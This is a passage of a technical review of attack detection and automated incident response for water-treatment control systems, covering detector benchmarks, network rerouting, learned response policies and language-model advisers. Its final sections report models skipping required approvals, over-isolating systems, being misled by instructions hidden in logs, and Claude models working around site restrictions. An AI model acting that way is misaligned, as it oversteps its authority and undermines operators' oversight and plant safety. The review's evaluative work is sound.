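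Nijsse and colleagues left SWaT's chemical analysers out of their detector's training because the baseline readings had shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between recordings. Without those readings, the model can't directly detect a wrong chemical dose, and tampering with dosing is one of the attacks a water utility has most reason to fear.

Utilities could train a detector together on more varied data, each sending only model updates and keeping its readings private. But a compromised member could train the shared model to classify an attack as normal. When Nijsse and colleagues simulated this with three compromised members out of ten, the detector's recall on the targeted attacks fell by 11.7 percentage points. When the updates were combined by ordinary averaging, excluding members whose data broke the nine physical rules removed 82 per cent of the damage.

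### How the counting inflated scores

Many published scores use a generous convention called point adjustment. If the detector flags even one reading during an attack, researchers count every reading in that attack as detected. They reason that one alarm is enough to alert an operator, but a detector that flags a single reading by chance also gets credit for the whole attack.

A detector that flags 5 per cent of readings at random has a recall of 5 per cent when each reading is scored separately. If a single flag counts as detecting the whole attack, recall rises to about 95 per cent for attacks that last 10 minutes at a plant that records a reading every 10 seconds. Each attack then spans 60 readings, and the probability of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent.

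If all attacks are this long and fill 12 per cent of the record, precision rises from 12 to 72 per cent. The usual summary score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The detector's score rises from 0.07 to 0.82, although it uses no information about the plant. In 2022, Kim and colleagues showed the same effect on real benchmarks, where random anomaly scores could match or beat published detectors under point adjustment.

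Point adjustment doesn't change the number of false alarms, so the estimates in the table hold whether or not the researchers used it. But it hides delays, because an alarm in the last minute of a long attack counts the same as one in the first. Delays matter because in the simulated attacks in *RISK*, the water process typically had only seconds left to recover.

Counting each reading separately is also flawed, because long attacks dominate the result. According to figures in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), SWaT's attacks last about 15 hours in total. One disruption of the filters accounts for about 10 of those hours. A model that detected only that attack would still have a recall of about two-thirds.

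Nijsse and colleagues found that making a detector miss three chosen attacks can change its overall F1 by less than 0.01, so they measured recall on those attacks separately. For a utility, the most useful figures would be how many separate attacks a detector caught, how long it took to catch each one, and how many false alarms it raised per day. The recent SWaT scores above give none of these directly.

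### Outside teams attack the plant

A live exercise avoids some of these problems because the people who build the detector don't choose the attacks. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* describes two such events on SWaT, in 2016 and 2017. The attacking teams, from companies and universities, received technical details of the plant and public papers on the defences in advance, while the defenders could only raise alarms. In 2016 each team had 12 hours to observe the network and 3 hours to attack.

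The detector, Water Defense, used physical rules programmed into the PLCs. In 2016 it detected 10 of 18 attacks, all 10 immediately. In 2017 it detected 21 of 31, and a second copy that read its data from the historian detected 24. That copy detected three attacks on the historian's data that never reached the PLCs.

One 2017 team tried to drain a tank without setting off an alarm and lowered the water level from 820 to 320 mm, but both copies of the detection system detected the attack. Another team raised the pressure across the membrane filters to a dangerous level. This set off an alarm at once because a rule required the feed pump to be off at that pressure.

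Six of the eight attacks missed in 2016 had no effect on the water process while the organisers were watching. In one, the attackers turned the SCADA screen grey, so the operators couldn't see the plant, which was running normally. Rules based on the physical process can't detect this kind of attack, but a network detector might.

The dosing attacks are more worrying. In 2016 Water Defense missed an attack on a chemical pump because it had no rules about water chemistry. In 2017 it caught three of four dosing attacks but missed one that changed the dose of sodium hypochlorite, the chlorine solution that many utilities use as a disinfectant.

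The detector also missed several brief attacks on the units that pass sensor signals to the PLCs. The PLC had kept the last values it received, and the detector's rules checked those values. Isolation can freeze readings in the same way, so a tool that cuts a sensor link may leave the detector checking old values when it is needed to show whether the isolation is working.

Requiring two kinds of evidence can catch more attacks with fewer false alarms. In *Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time*, Ike, Landen and colleagues (2023) first look for unusual commands from the SCADA computers, then check the process for a matching change once the equipment has had its normal time to respond. In tests on data from 11 industrial processes, this method linked 98.3 per cent of attacks to their effects, with 0.8 per cent false positives. The best earlier method linked 78.3 per cent, with 13.7 per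 cent false positives.

The method raises an alarm only after the process has started to change, and it can't identify who gave a command. Ike and colleagues use Oldsmar as their main example of an attack, but an operator there who raised the setting by accident would have produced the same two signals.

### Rerouting traffic after an alarm

The response experiments mostly use software-defined networking, in which a central program controls where every switch sends each packet. This allows a security tool to redirect one device's traffic without unplugging anything.

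*Virtual incident response functions in control systems* (Piedrahita, Gaur and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype that responds to attacks on sensors and controllers. It removes the suspect device from an emulated control network and reroutes the traffic. It replaces a suspect sensor's readings with a model's estimate, and a suspect PLC with a backup controller. Unlike ordinary isolation, this response is meant to keep the control loop running.

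An estimate can replace some sensors for much longer than others. If the inflow meter on the 1,000 m³ hill tank from the earlier example reads 2 per cent too high at 250 m³/h, a level estimate based on flow would drift by 5 m³ an hour. After eight hours the error would be 4 per cent of the tank's capacity, which is small enough to get through a night. Chlorine is harder to estimate because the amount the water consumes varies with its quality. The tank level estimate will also be wrong if the attacker has forged the flow readings.

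Salazar and Cardenas (2019), in *Enhancing the Resiliency of Cyber-Physical Systems with Software-Defined Networks*, extended this work by moving the attacker instead of the sensor. They simulated a water purification plant with three PLCs and two tanks, along with a decoy copy. After an alarm, the switches send the attacker's traffic to the decoy, so the attacker keeps issuing commands that have no effect on the real plant.

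They moved a test connection in this way 100 times. At first each move interrupted the connection for about 25 seconds, long enough to make an attacker suspicious. This happened because the decoy devices had different hardware addresses from the real ones, and the attacker's computer had to look them up. When the switches translated the addresses automatically, each move lost at most one packet.

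The test measured only this connection, not tank levels or dosing. Salazar and Cardenas also assumed that the attacker had been detected. A false alarm could be dangerous here. If the tool moved an operator's workstation by mistake, the operator would see convincing readings from a plant that doesn't exist, rather than a blank screen that would make the problem obvious. The operator might then adjust a dose without noticing that the change had no effect.

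Limiting the tool's actions could reduce this risk. *Automated Incident Response for Industrial Control Systems Leveraging Software-defined Networking* describes a prototype that classifies devices and links and permits only certain responses for each class. A utility could use such a system to forbid redirecting an operator screen.

### Moving programs and rewriting firewall rules

Vaudey, Delaval and colleagues (2024) in Grenoble built a system that cuts a compromised device off from the network and restores its functions by moving its control programs to healthy devices. A solver chooses a device for each program based on the devices' memory and security levels and the connections the program needs. The software then rewrites the firewall rules so that the moved programs can communicate. It also transfers each program's current state, because restarting a sequence such as a filter wash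 at the wrong step could cause trouble.

The group tested this on a model factory, a small training kit run by real industrial controllers. LIG's summary of the doctoral thesis, *Reconfiguration des systèmes de contrôle industriels en réaction aux cyberattaques* (2025), reports that the system reconfigured itself fast enough to keep the factory under control as devices were compromised. On large computer-generated plants, finding a new arrangement took too long for a real-time response, so the thesis also tries quicker approximate methods and plans worked out in advance. The group also measured how many devices an attacker could compromise before a critical program had to stop, according to *Self-reconfiguration of industrial control systems as a response to cyberattacks*.

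Many water plants would need new equipment before they could use this method. If a chlorine pump is wired directly to the suspect PLC's output card, another PLC can run the dosing program but can't drive the pump. The method suits plants where several controllers can reach the pumps and sensors over a network.

A narrower response puts both the detector and the firewall inside the PLC. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) describes a detector that adds blocking rules when a flood of traffic could overwhelm the controller. Its developers tested it in six attack scenarios and measured whether the extra work slowed the PLC's control loop. Because the rules block only flooding, a mistaken block should do less harm than isolating the whole controller, although it could still cut off an operator screen that sends a lot of traffic.

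SWaT would allow a more demanding test of all these responses. Researchers could trigger a false alarm, let the tool act, and record the tank levels and chemical doses until the plant was back to normal. This would measure the disruption caused by a needless isolation, at least for a plant that treats 19 litres a minute.

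## Learned response policies tested in simulation

Researchers carried out 36 attacks in four days on the SWaT water treatment testbed. A learned response policy needs tens of thousands of attacks to train on, so developers train it in a simulator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The software learns only from the penalties that follow its actions, without being told which action was right, so a harm that the developers left out of the simulation has no influence on the policy.

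### Deciding on incomplete evidence

Two studies from autumn 2026 model the defender's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The system has a hidden state, such as how far the attacker has got and whether the tanks work normally. The defender sees only noisy observations, such as packet counts, combines them into a belief about that state, and then picks an action. Each step carries a penalty that depends on the state and the action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and both sides' current actions.

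After each observation, the software updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

new belief in a state ∝ probability of the observation in that state × old belief

Suppose the software estimates a 10 per cent chance that a tank is corrupted. It then detects a high packet count, which occurs in 60 per cent of periods when a tank is corrupted and 20 per cent when it isn't. Multiplying the chance of each state by the rate of high counts in that state gives 0.06 for corrupted (0.1 × 0.6) and 0.18 for not corrupted (0.9 × 0.2), so the estimated chance of corruption rises to 0.06 / 0.24, or 25 per cent. A second high count raises it to 50 per cent if the two counts are independent evidence, which, as with repeated alerts, they may not be.

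### Two tanks and three supervisory machines

In the replica that Le and Stadler built, each of the three supervisory machines is in one of five conditions. These range from undiscovered to "inspected", which means the attacker has learned how the machine commands the PLCs. Each of the two tanks is either normal or corrupted. Combined with the attacker's last move, these conditions give 7,500 possible states. Every 30 seconds the defender chooses one of seven actions: do nothing, reset one of the three machines, reset the process at one of the two tanks, or reset everything.

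| Condition or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Machine scanned by the attacker | 0.2 per step |
| Machine exploited | 1.5 per step |
| Machine inspected | 3.5 per step |
| Tank corrupted | 10 per step |
| Reset one machine | 2 |
| Reset one tank's process | 3 |
| Reset everything | 12 |

These penalties determine how sure the defender must be that a tank is corrupted before resetting it. For a defender looking one step ahead, leaving the tank alone carries an expected penalty of 10 times the estimated probability that it is corrupted, while resetting it carries a penalty of 3. Resetting is therefore better once that probability exceeds 30 per cent. In the example above, the defender would wait after the first high count and reset after the second.

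Looking only one step ahead can be a mistake. An exploited machine adds a penalty of 1.5 per step and a reset adds 2, so a one-step rule would leave the machine alone even if the break-in were certain. But the attacker may inspect the machine next, which raises the penalty to 3.5 per step, and then corrupt a tank. Resetting only the tank helps only briefly, because an attacker who still holds an inspected machine can corrupt the tank again 30 seconds later. Reinforcement learning can discover such sequences because it minimises the total penalty over a whole episode, here 100 steps.

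Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, about two weeks, to learn how traffic looks during each kind of attack. Covering every combination of state and defensive action would have taken about 100 million periods, or roughly a century, so they simplified the model to make packet counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at that moment. The model therefore leaves out any change in traffic that a reset causes, such as machines reconnecting at new addresses.

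They then trained policies against three attackers. One takes the shortest path to the tanks, one explores the network first, and one avoids machines the defender has recently reset. Each training run covered 50,000 simulated episodes, equivalent to nearly five years of operation, and the methods converged on a policy in about an hour on a laptop processor. Finally, they ran each policy on the replica for 20 episodes against each attacker.

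The best policy used a belief built from 500 sampled states. On the replica, it performed almost as well as an ideal defender that could see every move the attacker made. Policies that used only the latest packet counts did worse, and giving them four periods of counts instead of one didn't help. In the simulator, the best policy also beat the one-step threshold rule against all three attackers.

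Le and Stadler's results are good evidence that packet counts can be enough to follow an attack through a small network. They are weaker evidence about when to reset equipment, because the researchers chose the reset penalties and have yet to include operational safety. Resets in their model also take effect at once, whereas a real PLC may take minutes to return to service.

The attacker is also present in every episode and can move every 30 seconds, so it could reach a tank two and a half minutes after its first scan. A policy trained under these conditions may reset machines too readily at a plant attacked once in two years. Counting its resets over a simulated year without an attacker would be an easy way to check.

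### A simulated factory

*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) tested milder actions on a larger site, a simulated factory with 120 employees, three production cells and 74 networked devices, including 12 PLCs. The attacker uses AI to write a convincing maintenance email, steals an engineer's password, logs in remotely, moves through the network and tries to change a PLC's program.

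The study compares four strategies over 1,000 simulated attacks. The static baseline keeps the site's existing segmentation, logging and access rules. The second adds fixed extra monitoring at the remote gateway and the engineering workstation. The third, rule-based adaptation, tightens security when a signal crosses a threshold. The fourth, ADS-OT, is a learned policy that combines the signals into a belief.

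| Strategy | Attacks that reached the process | Minutes to detect | Minutes to contain | False positives a day | Burden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static baseline | 24.7% | 196 | 310 | 9 | 22 |
| Extra fixed monitoring | 13.1% | 134 | 220 | 13 | 31 |
| Rule-based adaptation | 7.1% | 86 | 145 | 22 | 44 |
| ADS-OT | 3.3% | 51 | 90 | 11 | 36 |

ADS-OT does better because it can act on signals too weak to justify drastic action. After an unusual login, it may ask for a second form of authentication and record the session, neither of which affects the process. If engineering software then starts on the workstation outside a maintenance period, the policy proposes decoy project files and closer checks on commands to the PLCs. A person must still approve blocking any traffic that the process depends on.

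Containment time is measured from the attacker's first action, usually long before anyone touches a PLC, so 90 minutes can't be compared directly with the 20 minutes in which the example wet well overflowed. The average times also leave out attacks that the defender never contained.

Eleven false positives a day is half as many as under the rule-based strategy, but a utility attacked once every two years would still see about 8,000 for each real attack. That may be tolerable if the tool responds only by logging more. If each false positive cut off a workstation, staff would soon turn the tool off.

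The burden index runs from 0 to 100 and is a weighted sum of analysts' workload, data storage, computing, and delay added to control traffic. It leaves out lost production and physical harm, so a strategy that stopped a production cell for a whole shift could get a better score than one that merely stored more logs. Ghanem recommends also counting violations of safety limits, but the published results don't include such a count. A water utility can therefore learn very little from ADS-OT's lower burden (36, against 44 for the rule-based strategy) about which strategy would be less likely to interrupt treatment.

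### Why a penalty is weaker than a block

During training, ADS-OT receives a large penalty for unsafe actions. Ghanem adds a safety shield, a separate check that blocks any proposed action that breaks fixed plant rules, whatever the AI recommends:

a_exec = π(b) if Σ(π(b), b) = 1; otherwise a_safe

Here b is the current belief and π(b) is the action the policy proposes. The shield, Σ, returns 1 if that action passes every rule. The system then executes an action, a_exec, which is the proposed action if it passed and otherwise a fallback, a_safe, such as making no change or only increasing passive monitoring.

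A policy trained with a penalty for an action will still take that action if the expected benefit is larger. Suppose the penalty for stopping a chlorine pump is 50, and the policy estimates a 60 per cent chance that stopping it would prevent an attack scored as a loss of 100. Stopping the pump reduces the expected loss by 60, so the policy stops it. A penalty of 1,000 would outweigh this benefit, but a neural network can still choose badly in situations that were rare in its training. If the shield's rule forbids stopping the pump while water is flowing, the shield blocks the command before it leaves the system, whatever the expected benefit.

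A shield can still fail if nobody wrote the relevant rule, or if it checks the rule against wrong information. In Ghanem's equation, the shield receives the same belief as the policy, so an error in that belief could affect both. A shield enforcing a rule about chlorine or tank levels would be safer if it read the instruments directly. The fallback of leaving everything as it is may not be safe either, because it lets an intruder who is changing the chlorine dose continue.

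Ghanem's results don't reveal how much the shield contributed, because all four strategies obeyed the same hard limits.

### A defence that disturbed the dosing

In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) ran their system without its shield and measured how the defender's own actions affected the water. The system keeps changing the network addresses of controllers and operator screens so that an intruder can't map the plant. This is neither isolation nor a reset, but each change can briefly interrupt communication, so it carries a small version of the same risk.

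The tests used an emulated network joined to a simulation of SWaT's tanks and chemical dosing. The shield uses a neural network to forecast the tank levels and pH (acidity) for the next ten seconds. It allows an address change only if the forecast stays well inside the plant's alarm limits. For pH, those limits are 6.75 and 7.25, and the forecast must stay between about 6.82 and 7.18. The system also keeps the old address working for 16 milliseconds after each change so that messages already in transit can arrive.

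The team ran each method 50 times for 30 minutes. A violation means pH or a tank level was outside its limits in two successive one-second readings. Tracking error is the average squared distance from the target.

| Method | Messages lost | Tracking error | Violations in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No address changes | 0% | 0.042 | 0 |
| Changes at random times | 15.3% | 1.850 | 18 |
| Earlier learned policy, no physical model | 5.9% | 0.920 | 5 |
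| BALLAST | 0.08% | 0.048 | 0 |
| BALLAST without the shield | 7.2% | 1.250 | 8 |
| BALLAST without the overlap of addresses | 11.3% | 0.055 | 0 |

No attacker was tampering with the pumps in these runs, so the violations came from the defence. Random address changes were worse for the process than no defence. In the last row, the system lost more than a tenth of its messages but the water was almost unaffected, because the shield allowed changes only when the process was steady. A lost command does harm when a valve or pump is due to move, since the equipment stays in the wrong position until the next control cycle half a second later. This assumes that control commands cross the network whose addresses are changing. A PLC wired directly to its pump and analyser would be unaffected.

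The comparison doesn't fairly test a penalty against a block. Without the shield, the policy was penalized for lost messages but not for bad pH, so protecting the water didn't improve its reward. The experiments didn't include a version penalized for breaking the physical limits.

Zero violations in 50 runs does not prove that the method is safe, because the true rate could be as high as 5.8 per cent of runs (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). At one run every half hour, that would be nearly three runs with violations a day. Results got worse when the forecasting model no longer matched the equipment. With a 10 per cent error in a pump's efficiency, there was one violation in 50 runs, and with several such errors together there were five, as many as under the earlier policy that had no physical model.

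Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler shield, which checks only whether the process is currently near its target, might work just as well because tank levels take minutes to change while an address change takes milliseconds. They haven't tested this simpler shield, and they haven't tested their system on industrial switches. In published measurements, one commercial switch took up to 22 seconds in rare cases to apply a change it had already confirmed.

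### Costs that researchers chose

Most studies of learned responses assume the cost of the defender's actions. An early example, *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (Mern, Hatch and colleagues, 2021), simulated a network with 50 PLCs and an attacker who prepares for months. The learned defender protected more machines than an automated playbook while taking less disruptive actions, and it coped better when the attacker changed tactics. But the researchers assigned each action's disruption cost themselves, and the simulation contains no physical process. It also produces only about 1.4 false alerts a day, fewer than any of the SWaT detectors in the earlier table.

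*Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) includes isolation as an action that temporarily quarantines part of a simulated industrial network. Its reward formula subtracts 0.1 for each compromised subsystem and gives fixed weights to downtime and uptime. The formula doesn't distinguish between subsystems, so an hour without a chlorine controller would count the same as an hour without a reporting server.

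*The MAL Simulator* (2026) sets the penalty for shutting off a machine equal to the value the researchers assigned to its availability. Restricting the machine's connections carries half that penalty, on the reasoning that users can still work within its own part of the network. This is sensible for an office, but at a pumping station, losing the connection may do no harm if a float switch runs the pump, or nearly as much harm as losing the controller if the controller receives the tank level over that link.

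| Study | Defender's strongest action | Cost of that action |
|---|---|---|
| Le and Stadler | Reset all machines and tank processes | Assumed |
| Ghanem | Restrict commands or a network path, with approval | Workload, storage, computing and delay only |
| Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues | Change network addresses | Measured on a simulated process |
| Mern and colleagues | Take mitigation actions on network machines | Assumed |
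| *The MAL Simulator* | Shut off a machine | Assumed |

The penalty assumed for resetting a tank's process can determine whether the tank is reset. If that penalty were 8 instead of 3 in Le and Stadler's model, the one-step threshold for a reset would rise from 30 to 80 per cent. With any penalty above 10, a one-step rule would never reset the tank, even if it were certain that an attacker had corrupted it.

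A utility could calculate much of this penalty instead of choosing it. Suppose a reset stops the pumps for 3 minutes. The example hill tank loses 7.5 m³ of the 350 m³ above its reserve, so the reset does little harm. The example wet well gains 6 m³ and has room for 40 m³, so the reset is acceptable there too. But if the PLC takes 20 minutes to restart, sewage overflows. A simulator that included the tank and the wet well could penalize the policy for each of these outcomes, and the policy could learn to reset the wet well's controller only when the well is nearly empty.

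### From the simulator to a live network

A policy trained in simulation may also fail if false alarms are more frequent than the simulation assumed. In *The MAL Simulator*, the noisier of two training conditions gave each attack step a 1 per cent chance of a false alert. The researchers estimated a rate of 3.3 per cent on ADS-24, the more realistic network that the simulator imitates, with simulated users at work. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested a learned agent on that network. The agent achieved a lower combined cost of attack and defence than a hand-written rule, but the researchers call the approach "still far from being practical", mainly because it is so sensitive to false alerts. They also doubt that a single cost number can express everything that users and operators need.

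Le and Stadler found a similar gap on a smaller scale. Their best policy performed less well on the replica than in the simulator, though it still beat the other learned policies. In both cases, the policies' ranking held up better than their scores on a more realistic network. Simulation is therefore useful for rejecting a poor policy before it reaches a plant and for finding the conditions in which a good one fails, but its percentages are much less reliable as forecasts. ADS-OT's 3.3 per cent, for instance, depends on one invented factory, one kind of attack and telemetry that Ghanem assumes to be reliable. That assumption would fail if an intruder switched off the logging.

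## Language models tested as incident advisers

Unlike Le and Stadler's learned policy, which could choose from only seven actions, a language model can recommend anything it can put into words. It can therefore help in incidents nobody prepared for, but it can also recommend useless or harmful steps. Researchers have tested such advisers mostly on office and cloud networks, and very rarely on industrial ones.

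### How an adviser drafts a plan

The language model starts with an incident record of alerts, log entries and a short description of the affected systems. It may then search the organisation's procedures and public databases of software flaws, and add what it finds to the record. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes this process, called retrieval, as a way to reduce plausible but wrong answers and fill gaps in specialist knowledge. The model then drafts a list of steps. If developers have given it tools, it can also run searches or send commands, and use the results to revise the list.

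Retrieving relevant documents can change a model's advice from isolation to something more specific. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) gives the example of a flaw discovered after the model's training. The model recommends isolating the host when it has no information about the flaw, but recommends targeted fixes when it retrieves a description of it. At a water plant, the documents would also need to list what each controller runs and its fail state, and some utilities may have that information only on paper.

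### Plans for 200 real incidents

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' incident response plans follow an organisation's rules. It used 200 closed incidents from a security team in the financial sector, mostly malware and suspicious activity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 drafted plans from a list of five actions: collect evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator credentials, block an outside address, and restore a machine. Each model drafted two plans for every incident, one with the rules in its prompt and one without, for 800 plans in total. The models couldn't carry out any of the actions.

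A plan had to follow four rules. It had to isolate a machine if the logs showed a particular sign that an outsider was running commands on it, and collect evidence before restoring a machine. Isolating a machine required approval, and so did restoring one.

| Model | Rules in prompt | Plans that broke a rule | Steps that matched the analysts' | Same, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 36% | 83% | 95% |
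| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 87% | 67% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 54% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 47% | 81% | 97% |

Adding the rules to the prompt made Claude's plans much worse and GPT's slightly better. Three reruns gave nearly the same totals, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. The study doesn't establish why they occurred, but the rules about restoring machines may have made Claude more likely to include that step.

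Every violation was a missing approval, 431 for restoring a machine and 35 for isolating one. No plan broke the evidence rule, which requires collecting evidence before restoring a machine. That rule doesn't cover isolation or credential resets, so the study doesn't measure how often plans skip collecting evidence in general.

The analysts' own responses broke no rules in the 200 incidents, but their comparison with the models is weak. The researchers had no approval logs, so they inferred the analysts' approvals from the recorded tasks. No analyst's record included restoring a machine, so the analysts couldn't have broken the rule on restoring machines. The models also had no way to write "restore this machine if the manager agrees", so some of the plans that broke a rule may have been sensible suggestions that only needed approval.

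The isolation figures are more worrying for a utility. Analysts appear to have isolated a machine in 191 of the 200 incidents. The models recommended isolation about as often overall, in roughly 95 per cent of cases, but the published totals imply that they also recommended it in 35 of the 36 plans they drafted for the nine incidents in which the analysts had not isolated a machine. Isolating one more laptop disrupts an office little, but at a water plant the same tendency would mean recommending isolation for almost any alert about a controller.

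Barbieri and colleagues then ran each plan through a checker, an ordinary program that applies the rules to the plan's steps before an analyst sees them. If a plan contains only a restoration, for example, the checker adds evidence collection and removes the restoration until someone approves it. The checker changed 56 per cent of the plans and removed all 466 unapproved actions, without removing any step that the analysts had taken.

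The plans left out about two-thirds of the analysts' resets of administrator credentials, and the checker didn't add them because no rule required them. Removing an unapproved isolation could also hide a step the plant urgently needs. The researchers tried an alternative that keeps unapproved isolations in the plan and marks them for approval. This gives analysts more to read but suits a utility better.

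### Too much containment, too little cleaning up

*OpenSec* (2026) tested models that could carry out containment themselves, in incidents that included misleading evidence planted by an adversary. Each model handled 40 incidents. The table gives the results for three of the models.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence |
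|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

Claude appears the most careful mainly because it acted less often. It made at least one wrong containment in 72 per cent of the incidents where it contained something, compared with 77 per cent for Gemini and 82.5 per cent for GPT. All the models identified the real threat when they acted. They erred by also cutting off other things, which at a water plant could include the chlorine controller.

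*SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models ten compromised cloud systems and graded the models' responses against 280 checkpoints written by security experts. The models reliably found the problems that alerts had flagged, but they struggled to look for problems that no alert had flagged and to remove everything the attacker had left behind. A utility that reconnected a controller on such a model's advice might let the intruder back in.

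### Fewer invented actions

*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) defines a hallucinated action as one that doesn't bring recovery closer, however plausible it sounds. Its examples include patching a flaw that doesn't exist and shutting down a component unrelated to the incident. Such a shutdown creates a new disruption for staff to fix.

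Their 2025 method uses a small model specially trained for incident response. It plans ahead the way Gao and colleagues' agent does, and considers three candidate actions at each step. The researchers tested it on logs from 25 incidents, mostly on Windows and Linux servers. They measured recovery time in steps, counting an action twice if it included unnecessary work.

| Model | Steps to recover | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
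|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, full method | 13.5 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Small model without planning | 20.9 | 15.9% | 7.8% |
| Small model without special training | 25.7 | 20.5% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.2 | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1 | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.3 | 12.3% | 4.2% |

Even at the best error rate, a six-step plan would contain at least one ineffective action 41 per cent of the time if errors were independent. Hammar and colleagues conclude that, in most cases, a person should validate the actions before anyone carries them out.

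Their 2026 method lets the tool decline to answer. The model again drafts several actions and predicts the remaining recovery time after each. The tool then measures how well the predictions agree:

consistency = exp(−β × variance of the predicted times)

The constant β sets how quickly disagreement lowers the score. With β at 0.1, predictions of 9, 10 and 11 steps give a consistency of 0.94, while 4, 10 and 16 give 0.09. If the threshold is 0.5, the tool recommends an action in the first case and abstains in the second. When it abstains, it tests its best candidate in a digital twin, a software replica of the network, or gets feedback from an expert. It adds the result or feedback to the model's input, and the model generates new candidates. On four public datasets, this method shortened recovery by up to 30 per cent compared with leading models used on their own.

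The method can't catch an error that the model makes every time. If all three drafts recommend isolating the chlorine PLC and predict a ten-step recovery, the consistency is 1 and the tool recommends isolation. Hammar and colleagues also prove that a suitable threshold can limit how often the tool accepts a hallucinated choice, but setting it requires a sample of earlier hallucinated choices from the same kind of incident. To limit the rate to 1 per cent, a utility would need at least 99 of them. With fewer, the tool would always abstain. Few utilities have had enough incidents to supply such a sample, though they could perhaps simulate one.

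A larger problem for water plants is how the 2025 study measures recovery. It uses six yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the response has contained the attack, saved the evidence and restored services. Isolating a chlorine PLC can satisfy the containment condition while poorly disinfected water leaves the plant. The 2026 method allows extra constraints, so a utility could add one to rule out any action that lets the chlorine residual fall too low.

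### The few industrial tests

In *L2M-AID*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) combined a language model with learned response policies and tested the system on the SWaT records. The language model summarises what the attacker seems to be doing, and the policies use this summary to choose a response. The system detected 97.2 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of normal readings. At one check a minute, that is about 13 false alarms a day. In a second test, on synthetic attacks, removing the language model raised the false-positive rate from 1.8 to 4.9 per cent.

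One synthetic attack targeted a tank's level sensor. Within 30 seconds, the system ordered the isolation of the PLC controlling that part of the plant. The researchers credit this with preventing an overflow, but their test couldn't show that because it replayed recorded data, in which the tank levels stay the same whatever the system does. Isolating the real PLC might have left an inlet valve open. The system's mitigation software is allowed to take only reversible actions, but restoring a network link wouldn't reverse an overflow.

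*BlueSTAR* (2026) avoids replay by running its defence on live networks that combine office and OT systems. Fixed rules deal with clear-cut threats, and a language model connects weaker clues from several machines. The model contained attacks that the rules couldn't, and did no worse on the attacks that the rules could handle. Other software had to extract signs of attack first, because the raw logs were too large and noisy for the model. The scoring also counts disruption caused by the defence, weighted by the site's operational priorities. A water utility would have to choose those weights, and could get them wrong as easily as it could the reset penalties in a simulator.

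Results from office networks may not carry over to a plant, because an adviser's input usually covers hosts and alerts but not tank levels, fail states or who is on site. Suppose the same alert about the same PLC arrives twice. The first time, in the afternoon, the tank is full and an operator is at the local panel, so isolation is fairly safe. The second time, just before the morning peak, the tank is low and the nearest operator is 40 minutes away. The incident record looks the same both times, so the adviser has no basis for giving different advice. Retrieving the written recovery procedure doesn't solve this, because the process may already be in a state where that procedure is unsafe, as the attacks in *RISK* demonstrate.

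Most of the models in these tests are older than the GPT-6 models that broke into Zero Energy. Newer models probably make fewer factual mistakes, but no model can account for a tank level it hasn't been given. A useful experiment would be to give a model the same alerts with and without tank levels, fail states and staff locations, and have plant engineers compare the resulting plans.

### Typical errors in a water plant

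Suppose someone uses an engineering workstation to change the program of a chlorine PLC at 2 a.m. An adviser drafts this plan, invented here to illustrate the usual errors:

1. Isolate the PLC from the network.
2. Transfer the dosing to the backup PLC.
3. Erase the PLC and reload its program from the last backup.
4. Save a copy of the altered program as evidence.
5. Send an operator to test the chlorine residual.

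The first step would be sound for a laptop, but if the flow reading reaches the PLC over the network, isolation could freeze the reading and make the dose drift. The second step mistakes the plant's standby chlorine pump for a standby PLC, which doesn't exist. A tired manager might read this and assume the dosing is safe.

The third and fourth steps are in the wrong order, since erasing the PLC destroys the program that investigators need. The operator should also go first, to check whether the water is safe and run the dosing pump by hand if necessary. Deleting the second step and reordering the others as 5, 4, 1 and 3 would make the plan reasonable, provided the pump works without the PLC.

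With suitable rules, a checker like the one in *SOCpilot* could enforce this order, compare every device name with the plant's equipment list, and delay the isolation until the operator reported from the pump.

Text in logs can also mislead a language model adviser, because the model may treat untrusted text as instructions (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM agents security duality*).

### When the adviser can act

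A person can correct a model's bad plan before anyone follows it, but this is harder when the model has tools and can carry out steps itself. Some designs limit what the model can do, which helps only if it can't bypass the limits. *AgentSOC* (2026), for example, sends high-impact responses to an analyst and starts the others as dry runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models taking actions they shouldn't have on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. When a model couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

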